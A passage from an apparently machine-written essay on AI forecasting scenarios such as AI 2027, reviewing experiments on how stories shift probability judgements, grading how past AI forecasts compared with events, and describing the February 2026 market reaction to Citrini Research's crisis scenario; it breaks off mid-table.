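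People also have a sensible reason to like the longer statement. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" is less likely to be right than "between 3% and 12%", but it may be a more useful forecast. Lifland defended specific hypotheses in *AI 2027* for much the same reason. Tversky and Kahneman accept the point but doubt that it explains their results, since people made the same error in bets and numerical estimates. They also designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't measure how often people make such mistakes in everyday life.

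### Imagining one outcome

The Istanbul experiment tested whether people judge a story to be more likely than its own ending. For AI scenarios, it also matters whether reading a scenario raises people's estimate of how likely its ending is. A reader might know that the full plot of *AI 2027* is improbable and still finish it thinking an AI takeover is more likely than they did before.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1982 that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine a sequence of steps leading to it, a habit they called the *simulation heuristic*. If they are right, a writer who supplies the steps makes the event seem more likely, because readers don't have to imagine the steps themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's guide *Scenario Planning* recommends their paper to readers who want to know how people generate predictions.

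The early experiments gave people much less than a full set of steps. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't affect their predictions of the team's record.

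Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. If that is right, imagining an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely, even without reasons. But the groups were fairly small, because Carroll divided 97 students by candidate and task, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of explaining.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also found that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe to it later. The second result shows a change in behaviour, but the homeowners needn't have misjudged any probability. They may simply have realised that they would like cable television. Similarly, a policymaker who reads a vivid account of an AI disaster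 might do more to prevent one without thinking it any more likely.

Each participant in these experiments imagined a single outcome, like the reader of a story with one ending. *AI 2027* has two endings, and the experiments don't show whether the second weakens the effect of the first. Carroll's results suggest that imagining opposite outcomes shifts people's judgements in opposite directions, but he didn't ask anyone to imagine both.

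### Working through many futures

Philip Tetlock found that presenting several futures, the usual remedy for becoming attached to one, can cause a different problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking political experts to work through scenarios about whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was considering independence. They started with that simple question, then estimated the chances of more detailed futures that combined election results, a referendum, the state of the economy and how bitter relations became.

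The experts' probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should. The detailed futures were also meant to cover all the possibilities without overlapping, but Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that their probabilities added up to 158% on average. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their totals reached 209%. Econlib (2006) reports that in a similar exercise on Japan's economy, the foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected.

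Tetlock had the experts scale their numbers down to total 100%, but the foxes did not return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to about the level of the hedgehogs. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays together. She then considers four ways it could break up and gives each 15%, for a total of 60%. She gives 100% in total to the ways it could stay together. Dividing everything by 1.6 brings the total to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 37.5%, nearly twice her original estimate.

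Canada did not break up, so anything that made a break-up seem more likely necessarily reduced accuracy on that question. The same exercise might have helped experts who were too confident that the Soviet Union would survive. But the excessive totals would have been a mistake even if Canada had broken up. Readers of the five British AI scenarios could make the same mistake if asked to rate each scenario separately.

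Scenarios did better in a later and much larger experiment that Tetlock helped to run. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change and against giving rival outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to avoid overconfidence.

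The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first week after a question opened. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version used earlier, and lower is still better.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
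| Working in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole first year, both courses improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. But the benefit of scenario training was inconsistent. In the last week before questions closed, teams with scenario training did worse than untrained teams, scoring 0.24 against 0.22 (lower is better). The researchers kept only the probability course for the second year.

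This is probably the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can make forecasts more accurate, because it involved random assignment, real events and well over a thousand people. But the course combined scenarios with warnings about their typical errors, so we can't tell how much the scenarios contributed. And because the forecasters came up with their own scenarios, the experiment provides little evidence about people who read someone else's.

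### Experiments with planners

Companies use scenarios mainly to make better decisions, and a story that distorts a probability might still help with that. Paul Schoemaker argued that one bias could correct another. People who estimate next year's oil price tend to give too narrow a range because they are overconfident. If a detailed story makes an unusual price seem more believable than it should, they may widen the range to a more realistic one. Schoemaker (1993) tested how scenarios affect such ranges in two experiments, and tested the consistency of people's beliefs in two more. He concluded that scenario planning seems to work by using errors like the one in the Poland question to counteract overconfidence.

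This defence works only if the two errors are about the same size. Someone whose range is already wide enough would be worse off after reading the stories. Tetlock's foxes may be an example, since they were less prone to overconfidence and the scenarios harmed their forecasts the most. The defence also requires several contrasting scenarios, because one vivid story about expensive oil would shift the whole range upwards instead of widening it.

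In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment on framing bias with 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. For example, a manager may approve a project when told it has a 70% chance of success but reject it when told it has a 30% chance of failure. Students who used scenario planning showed less of this bias. Scenario planning also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. People who have just finished an elaborate exercise may feel that they decided well even if they didn't.

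Students may not behave like experienced managers, so Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) ran three field experiments with experts judging long-range investments. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* reports that using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall, but did change their opinions of particular investments, depending on how each fared in a given scenario. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that the experts often changed their choices dramatically and tended to move towards more flexible options.

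These experts were evaluating scenarios, so they resemble the officials who read AI scenarios more than Tetlock's experts or the trained forecasters do. The results may reflect sound judgement, since it's reasonable to think less of a new port if it would be useless in one believable future. But they may also mean that experts respond to whichever futures they happen to see, which would give whoever chooses the scenarios a good deal of influence over the decision. A more flexible investment also isn't necessarily better, since flexibility costs money and it may take decades to find out whether it was worth paying for.

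### Recent experiments on AI and policy stories

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) applied the older findings to stories about AI and national security. They argued that the more vivid and detailed these stories are, the more likely they will seem, and that frightening ones can make people ignore probability altogether. They inferred this from earlier research and did not test any AI stories on readers. They also cited a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Choosing scenarios this way could distort a government's priorities even if readers judged every probability correctly.

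Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested stories about policy risks in two experiments, one on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite cybersecurity with 894. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own life in a future where the risk had come true. Others read an expert's short account of the same risk, or wrote with the AI about something unrelated. The personal stories made the risks feel closer to people's own lives than the expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. They did so by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with unrelated writing. Reading the expert's account therefore also appears to have had an effect, of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations relative to unrelated writing.

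Helping to write a story thus had more effect than reading a short account, though the stories were also more personal. The AI mostly supplied concrete details, and the participants supplied feelings and a first-person point of view. But people can feel close to a risk without thinking it likely, as when a parent feels very close to the danger of a plane crash while knowing that a crash is very unlikely.

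Some of the largest changes in estimates came from a public event rather than an experiment. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

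Newcomers also have the most to learn, so a large change doesn't show that the event misled them. But the audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares is one of the book's authors. The event also mixed arguments with any stories the speakers told. People also became more confident, and those whose estimates rose most tended to gain the most confidence. Scenario planners usually hope people will leave less sure of what is coming.

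Three other studies have used designs that could help separate these effects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. One was from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, chosen as a vivid scenario of the near future. Another was an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the baseline was a news article that didn't mention extinction. This is close to a test of story against argument, but the texts also differ in their authors, claims and subjects. If Aschenbrenner's readers changed their minds more than Russell's, any of these differences could be the reason.

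*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's views before and after they read a packet of texts. One packet contained articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI, to check whether a single reading session could detectably change views. That packet can test the effect of alarming material, but not the effect of presenting it as a story.

The third, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), used 24 short scenarios about an invented AI product. Half the participants read only how people used the product, and half also read how it failed. Both groups then described a possible consequence and estimated how likely it was. The first group had to imagine a failure, while the second had read about one, so they were often judging different consequences. Asking both groups about the same event would better test the effect of reading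 about a failure.

### A test of best guesses against plausible stories

No published experiment seems to have given some readers a best-guess story about AI and others a merely plausible one, then compared the probabilities they reported. Studies in which people write AI scenarios can have other aims. Kieslich and colleagues, for example, wanted to collect a wide range of possible harms, not to find out whether writing about a harm made it seem more likely.

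Such an experiment would have to separate a story's contents from its label. Researchers could reuse the two short passages about AI agents in 2027, one about hiring programmers and the other about the hospital failure. Half of each passage's readers would see it labelled as the author's best guess, and the other half would see it labelled as a plausible scenario and not a prediction. At least some of the labels would be false, so the researchers would have to tell the readers afterwards.

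The experiment would also need two comparison groups. One would read something unrelated, to show what people think without the story. The other would read the hospital story's main claims as a plain list, with the same facts about AI but no characters, dates or plot. If the list changed people's estimates as much as the story did, the change came from the information rather than the storytelling.

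Afterwards, everyone would estimate the chance that unchecked AI code will cause a serious failure by the end of 2028. Some would answer about hospitals and others about any large organisation. The hospital figure should never be higher, because the broader question includes hospital failures. Everyone would also estimate the chance of an event neither story mentions, such as a law requiring people to check AI's work. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 400 people in each, or 2,400 for all six. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

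Readers may reasonably respond differently to the two labels. A best guess from someone with a good record is evidence about what will happen, so readers should give it some weight. A plausible story should raise a reader's estimate only if it describes a way the outcome could happen that the reader hadn't considered. It would be worrying if both labels had the same large effect, because a writer could then add "not a prediction" and still change readers' expectations as much as a forecaster does.

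To find out whether the changes were improvements, the researchers would need to include perhaps twenty questions that events will settle within a year, and score the answers. They could test writers in the same way. One group of forecasters would spend a day writing a best-guess scenario, another writing a plausible scenario, and a third researching the questions one at a time. If Kokotajlo is right that writing a best guess teaches its author things that other methods miss, the first group should score best.

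## How dated AI scenarios have compared with events

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI development by as much as their scenario, *AI 2027*, had shown for five months later. In February, the same group had estimated that progress was at only about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI improved quickly between the two estimates, but they also measure different things.

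### Five months ahead

The November result depends mostly on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and interviews with staff. METR combined the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests into one figure. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, that figure rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until about April 2027.

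Every step here is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about how hard the tests are gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure is near 1.1, events are probably still behind the story. The 80% is openly a guess. METR also concluded that changes in the growth of computing power don't explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

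The estimate still changed the group's forecasts. Everyone who wrote the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

If METR is right, the 2025 story was more accurate on this point than the mathematical model its authors built later. In the most aggressive version of that model, which was less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was under 4%. The authors had moved away from the story's dates and then back towards them. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026),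 and to November 2027 in August. This one case doesn't show that stories forecast better than models, since the story also got many other things wrong.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion eleven days after the update. Naam compared the length of the tasks that AI can do in *AI 2027* with what OpenAI and Google have found in their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the scenario's tasks were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The scenario's forecasters were projecting METR's test results, and real work is messier than a test, so the gap doesn't prove that they projected the tests badly. The gap is a bigger problem for the plot, in which AIs have to do real research. Naam and METR could both be right if AI speeds up research mainly by doing a great many short tasks.

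### How the group arrived at 65%

The February grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), turns the scenario's measurable predictions into a *pace of progress* multiplier. If a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will double in 12 months and it takes 18, the multiplier is 12 ÷ 18, or about 67%. A multiplier of 100% means events are on schedule, and 200% means they are moving twice as fast as the scenario predicted.

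The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

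The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue and valuation, and then averaged the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

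Suppose the seven computing predictions are at 95%, and four other categories have two predictions each, all at 55%. The 15 predictions then average 74%, but the five categories average 63%. The group preferred the category average because it is fairly confident about how much computing power companies will have and much less confident about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, but other choices would also have been defensible, and they give different dates.

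To get a date, the group stretched the rest of the scenario's timeline by the same factor. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of 2027 is 21 months after the scenario was published, and dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 months, or December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, which becomes about 51 months, or mid-2029. At 84%, the same calculation would give May 2027 and July 2028. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

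The scenario scored only 17% on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders mostly attributed this to the group changing its mind about the starting point. The group had written the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools made programmers slower. It later decided that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year. AI Futures Project suggested that this "arguably" made the grade too harsh. The scenario did get the level wrong, so a low mark for accuracy seems fair. But correcting the starting point gives little evidence of how fast the speed-up will grow, so the 17% was a poor basis for pushing back the later dates. Nine months later, events were five months ahead of the scenario on a closely related measure.

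### What changed by August

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, AI that could replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. However, they had dropped several older predictions about test scores and computing power, so the February and August figures are based on different sets of predictions.

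The largest error in August was about public concern, which the group had measured with a survey. The authors thought people were paying much more attention to AI than the survey showed, and wondered whether they should have chosen another measure. A reader replied that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly hear from people who react to AI news. One author agreed that the chosen measure deserves more trust if nothing else is known. He also passed on a suggestion to drop public concern, which would have raised the pace, on the grounds that public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Public concern can reasonably be left out of an estimate of when AI will reach some ability, but any judgment of the scenario's accuracy should include it.

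The story's political predictions had also been less accurate than its technological ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the passage on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because China had apparently not merged its AI companies' research or made computing power a much higher priority. American companies' security was also weaker than in the story. But the scenario's six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models looked about right, as one combined measure put the gap at four months. Traders on the prediction market Manifold had expected a similar split. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* listed a 70% chance that the leading company would reach the predicted revenue of $45 billion, and a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research.

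### The record of the 2021 essay

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is a harder test because he wrote it in August 2021, before ChatGPT's release. In 2025 one reader picked out 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 and graded them in about an hour, mostly by intuition.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
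| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of wrong predictions rose from about one in ten in the first two years to nearly one in three in 2024, as we would expect from a story in which each year builds on the one before. The reader thought the essay did better on technical claims than on AI's effects on society, and *AI 2027* shows the same pattern.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in his 2026 interview with Collier. He had predicted that AI would move from completing text to chatting, then to writing notes to itself before answering, and then to working as agents, and he thought he had been somewhat lucky to get the years right. He had also predicted that AI assistants would become genuinely useful in 2026, which Collier called "very spot-on". He expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover their training costs within about a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion at the end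 of that year, while training a model cost more than $100 million. He also predicted the American restrictions on selling chips to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

Kokotajlo was most wrong about propaganda. He expected highly partisan AIs and heavy AI censorship to split the internet, so that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives would be using entirely separate technology. But plenty of left-wing users stayed on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. Kokotajlo also expected companies to train agents on video games, with the board game Diplomacy as a main example, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research. He predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse.

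Kokotajlo overestimated some changes, but he underestimated chatbot use. His essay described hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and by his account the number is already in the billions.

### Forecasters who answered separate questions

The AI Digest's survey offers a comparison for 2025, because its forecasters also expected rapid progress but answered one question at a time. The table uses the results that Epoch AI reported. The last column shows the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected, a ratio roughly similar to the pace multiplier.

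| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual change as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
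| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The five test scores average 115%, so these forecasters were slightly too cautious about AI's abilities, while *AI 2027* was too bold about progress in general. But the two lists overlap very little. Both include SWE-bench, on which the survey and the scenario each expected higher scores than AI achieved. Both also overestimated public concern.

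The scenario's revenue forecast was clearly closer than the survey's, coming within about 10% of OpenAI's figure. However, the scenario came out in April 2025, when part of the year had already passed, and the survey's forecasters had started from an out-of-date figure. A fair comparison of the two methods would give both groups the same information on the same day.

The survey also asked for probabilities, so we can calculate Brier scores for its forecasts, which we can't do for a story without probabilities. The median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its danger ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for AI acting on its own. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

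A wider comparison suggests that forecasters who expected too much of AI were less wrong than those who expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. To find out whether scenario writers did better than these groups, someone would have to ask them all the same questions.

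Separate questions don't remove every dispute about what happened, either. In January 2026 one forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). By the summer the prediction seemed plainly wrong, but a closer look left it unclear whether it was.

### Why graders disagree

Grading a scenario requires deciding which of its sentences are predictions. The reader who graded the 2021 essay also asked an AI model to pick them out, and he accepted 23 of the 29 it found. The model had merged some predictions and missed others, but it found two that he had overlooked. The Manifold market left out anything that traders couldn't settle accurately. Such choices favour claims with numbers and dates, such as revenue forecasts, so a scenario's grade can depend very little on whether it was right about AIs having goals of their own.

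How partly right predictions are counted can matter just as much. The 2021 essay scores 54% if they count for nothing, 67% if they count as half, and 80% if they count in full. The chip restrictions show why the right weight isn't obvious. Predicting them at all in 2021 was impressive, but the essay dated them to 2024, and a company that had planned around that date would have been caught out two years early. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, uses a stricter rule. As Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. By that rule, last year's ten predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The report's latest list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence), so next year's grader will have to choose a definition.

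Even people who remember the year in question can disagree about whether a plainly worded prediction came true. Kokotajlo had written that hype about AI would begin to fade in 2024 and that chatbots would gain users more slowly. The 2025 grader thought this was among the essay's worst misses, while someone else thought it was exactly right. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on propaganda, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, in which case the prediction can't be graded.

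Authors who grade themselves know what they meant by ambiguous sentences, but they are also tempted to be generous. The available evidence doesn't show much generosity in the February grading. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, had put events only about a month behind the story in September 2025. That is five months of progress in six, a pace of about 83%, well above the 65% that the authors later gave themselves. But the authors still chose the measures, how to average them and what to drop. The grading of the 2021 essay wasn't fully independent either, since the reader who scored it changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo.

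Easy predictions can make any record look better. *AI 2027* describes companies training their models to follow a written document of goals and rules, which was already happening when the scenario came out. Its authors marked this as correct but admitted it was "an easy one". The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the real lead was between zero and two months. In a simple count, these are one hit and one miss, although the size of the lead matters much more to a story about a race.

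The grader of the 2021 essay rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to support it. Every prediction he marked as wrong was rated at least 3. Rating difficulty is better than only counting correct predictions, but he chose the ratings after the events, when a correct guess can look more obvious than it was.

Finally, people mostly grade scenarios they have heard of. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date on the 2021 essay could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled" history of the following years, and that accuracy is a large part of why people still read it. If 50 people had written such essays and each had a 4% chance of doing this well by luck, we should expect two to succeed, and readers would probably know only those two. Luck is a less convincing explanation here because far fewer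 than 50 people seem to have written anything so detailed in 2021. *AI 2027* is a better test in this respect because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

Kokotajlo thinks his record deserves some weight, "but not infinite". He told Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 essay but more changes in technology. His good record on chatbots and agents is decent evidence that he understands where AI's abilities are heading. It is weaker evidence that he can predict how people will respond to AI, since both scenarios have been less accurate about society than about the technology.

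### A fairer test

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair. When authors publish a scenario, they could also publish a list of perhaps 40 core claims, each with a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. They could set the weights then too, so that nobody has to choose between 65% and 84% after seeing the results. The list should include claims about politics and the AIs' behaviour, even if a panel has to judge them.

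Other people should then grade the claims. Two graders could work separately, so that readers see how often they disagree. The graders shouldn't know which claims came from the scenario, so the organisers could mix in rival claims for the same dates, some from forecasters who answered separate questions and some from extending current trends. If the scenario scores no better than the trend-based claims, its plot did not make it more accurate.

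The test would also have to include every scenario from a given period. For 2021, the other stories from AI Impacts' workshop would be a natural start. Even then, 40 claims would provide much less evidence than 40 independent ones, because if AI improves quickly, claims about test scores, revenue and agents will tend to come true together, so a writer who was right about one trend can look right about twenty things.

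### Stories that nobody called likely

These comparisons don't work for a scenario whose author never expected it to happen. The two years in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* end in 2027. If AI hasn't taken over by then, that won't show Clymer was wrong, because he wrote that he didn't expect such fast progress. A pace multiplier wouldn't measure his accuracy either, since he never claimed that the pace was likely.

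A critic can still test the mechanism, often without waiting for the date. The invented hospital story, for example, depends on two agents built on the same model making the same mistake. Researchers could measure how often this happens today by giving such pairs software with known faults and comparing them with pairs built on different models. If both kinds of pair did equally well, the story's core claim would fail, whether or not a hospital system ever failed.

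We can also test many plausible stories together. Suppose a group of writers says that each of its outcomes has at least a 5% chance of happening within ten years. If they are right and 20 such outcomes are independent, the chance that none happens is at most 36%, so a decade without any would be only weak evidence against their claim. With 100 independent outcomes, the chance is at most 0.6%, and we could fairly conclude that the writers' idea of "plausible" was too loose.

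A plausible scenario is mainly supposed to improve decisions, and planners can check whether it does only by keeping records. Officials would write down what they intend to do before reading the scenario, and afterwards what they changed and what it cost. Some years later, reviewers could compare them with officials who had the same facts but no scenario. A safety measure that nobody ends up needing may still have been worth buying, as insurance is, so the reviewers would have to judge whether the price was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

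## What happens when a scenario is read as a prediction

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday, 22 February 2026. Citrini Research wrote in the preface that the piece was not a prediction, and added that it hoped to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", the investor's term for unlikely but very bad outcomes. Share prices fell the next day, and by Wednesday people could bet on whether the scenario would come true.

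### One bad Monday

The S&P 500 lost about 1% that Monday, compared with 38% in the story. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman likened the reaction to that of listeners who mistook a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion for news.

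But other things had happened too. PBS News' *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026) put the tariffs first. President Trump had announced on Saturday that he would raise a new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15%. Anthropic had also released tools that threatened particular companies. The table combines the causes given by Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* and the market report *Stock Market Update*.

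| Company | Fall that day | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's Claude can modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that IBM's customers rely on |
| CrowdStrike | Nearly 10% | An Anthropic tool finds security flaws in code |
| KKR | 9% | Investors worried about the software companies that private equity firms own |
| American Express | 7% | Fear that AI will cut spending by people with high incomes, as in Citrini's essay |
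| Mastercard | Nearly 6% | Citrini's essay |

Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, wrote at midday that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and risen briefly before worries about AI hit software shares and then financial ones. Investors had known about the tariffs since Saturday, so worries about AI probably contributed more to the later fall than the tariffs did. But the timing doesn't show whether those worries came from the essay or from Anthropic's products. The fall in payment companies' shares is the best evidence that the essay mattered, because it discussed their business and the reports give no other specific news about them. A proper test would compare the companies Citrini named with similar companies it didn't name.

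Even a fall caused entirely by the essay wouldn't prove that investors mistook it for a prediction, because share prices depend on unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones. If a crisis would reduce the S&P 500 by 38%, a 1% fall makes sense for investors who now think the crisis is about 2.6 percentage points more likely. American Express's 7% fall is harder to explain this way. If the crisis would reduce the company's value by 60%, the fall implies that the crisis became about 12 points more likely, which is a large change for a story with little new data about card spending.

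Some investors may have sold only because they expected others to, which requires no opinion about 2028. Fortune (2026) quotes the Financial Times as saying that blog posts now move shares, or at least that people think they do, and that investors in an expensive market were looking for an excuse to sell.

### Citadel answers a forecast and a mechanism

Citadel Securities published its rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), on the Tuesday. Flight joked that economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead, yet someone could apparently infer the destruction of jobs "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical on Substack. The joke would be a good reply to a forecaster, but Citrini had claimed no such certainty. The news coverage also blurred the difference between a scenario and a prediction. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*,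 Lichtenberg (2026) calls the essay "highly speculative" fiction and a few paragraphs later writes that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath" in private credit.

Flight's other arguments mostly concern the mechanism in Citrini Research's story, so they apply whether or not the story was meant as a prediction. One is that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher at the time than a year earlier, whereas the story has layoffs beginning in early 2026. This is fair evidence against the story's first step, though companies could advertise for some engineers while laying off others.

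He also proposed a constraint on automation that the story leaves out. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Companies would stop replacing people at any task where AI costs more than a person. This seems right, but the constraint could take effect late. If chips and algorithms improve quickly enough, the price of a given piece of AI work can keep falling even as demand for it rises sharply.

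The central dispute is over whether the money AI saves companies will be spent. Flight argued that companies and their owners will spend, invest or pay in tax whatever AI saves them, so total demand can collapse only if workers' incomes do and the owners of capital spend nothing. The second condition is too strict. Suppose $100 moves from workers who spend $90 of it to shareholders who spend $40. Consumption falls by $50, and demand holds up only if investment or government spending rises by as much. In 2026, data-centre construction was filling some of that gap. Lichtenberg reports that Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, who generally sided with Citadel, thought a milder version of Citrini's story could happen. He had in mind the "Engels' pause" in industrialising Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

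### The story becomes a contract

On 25 February the prediction market Kalshi opened trading on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen before July 2028. The rules reproduced in Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* list five conditions, none of which mentions AI. The answer is "yes" if official releases show that at least three have occurred. The 2007–2009 financial crisis would have met this test within the same 28-month period, counted from the stock market's peak in October 2007.

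| Condition | Did the 2007–2009 crisis meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | No, it peaked at exactly 10.0% |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the contract opened | Yes, it fell by more than half |
| Home values down more than 10% in a year in any of six named cities | Yes, in Phoenix and Los Angeles among others |
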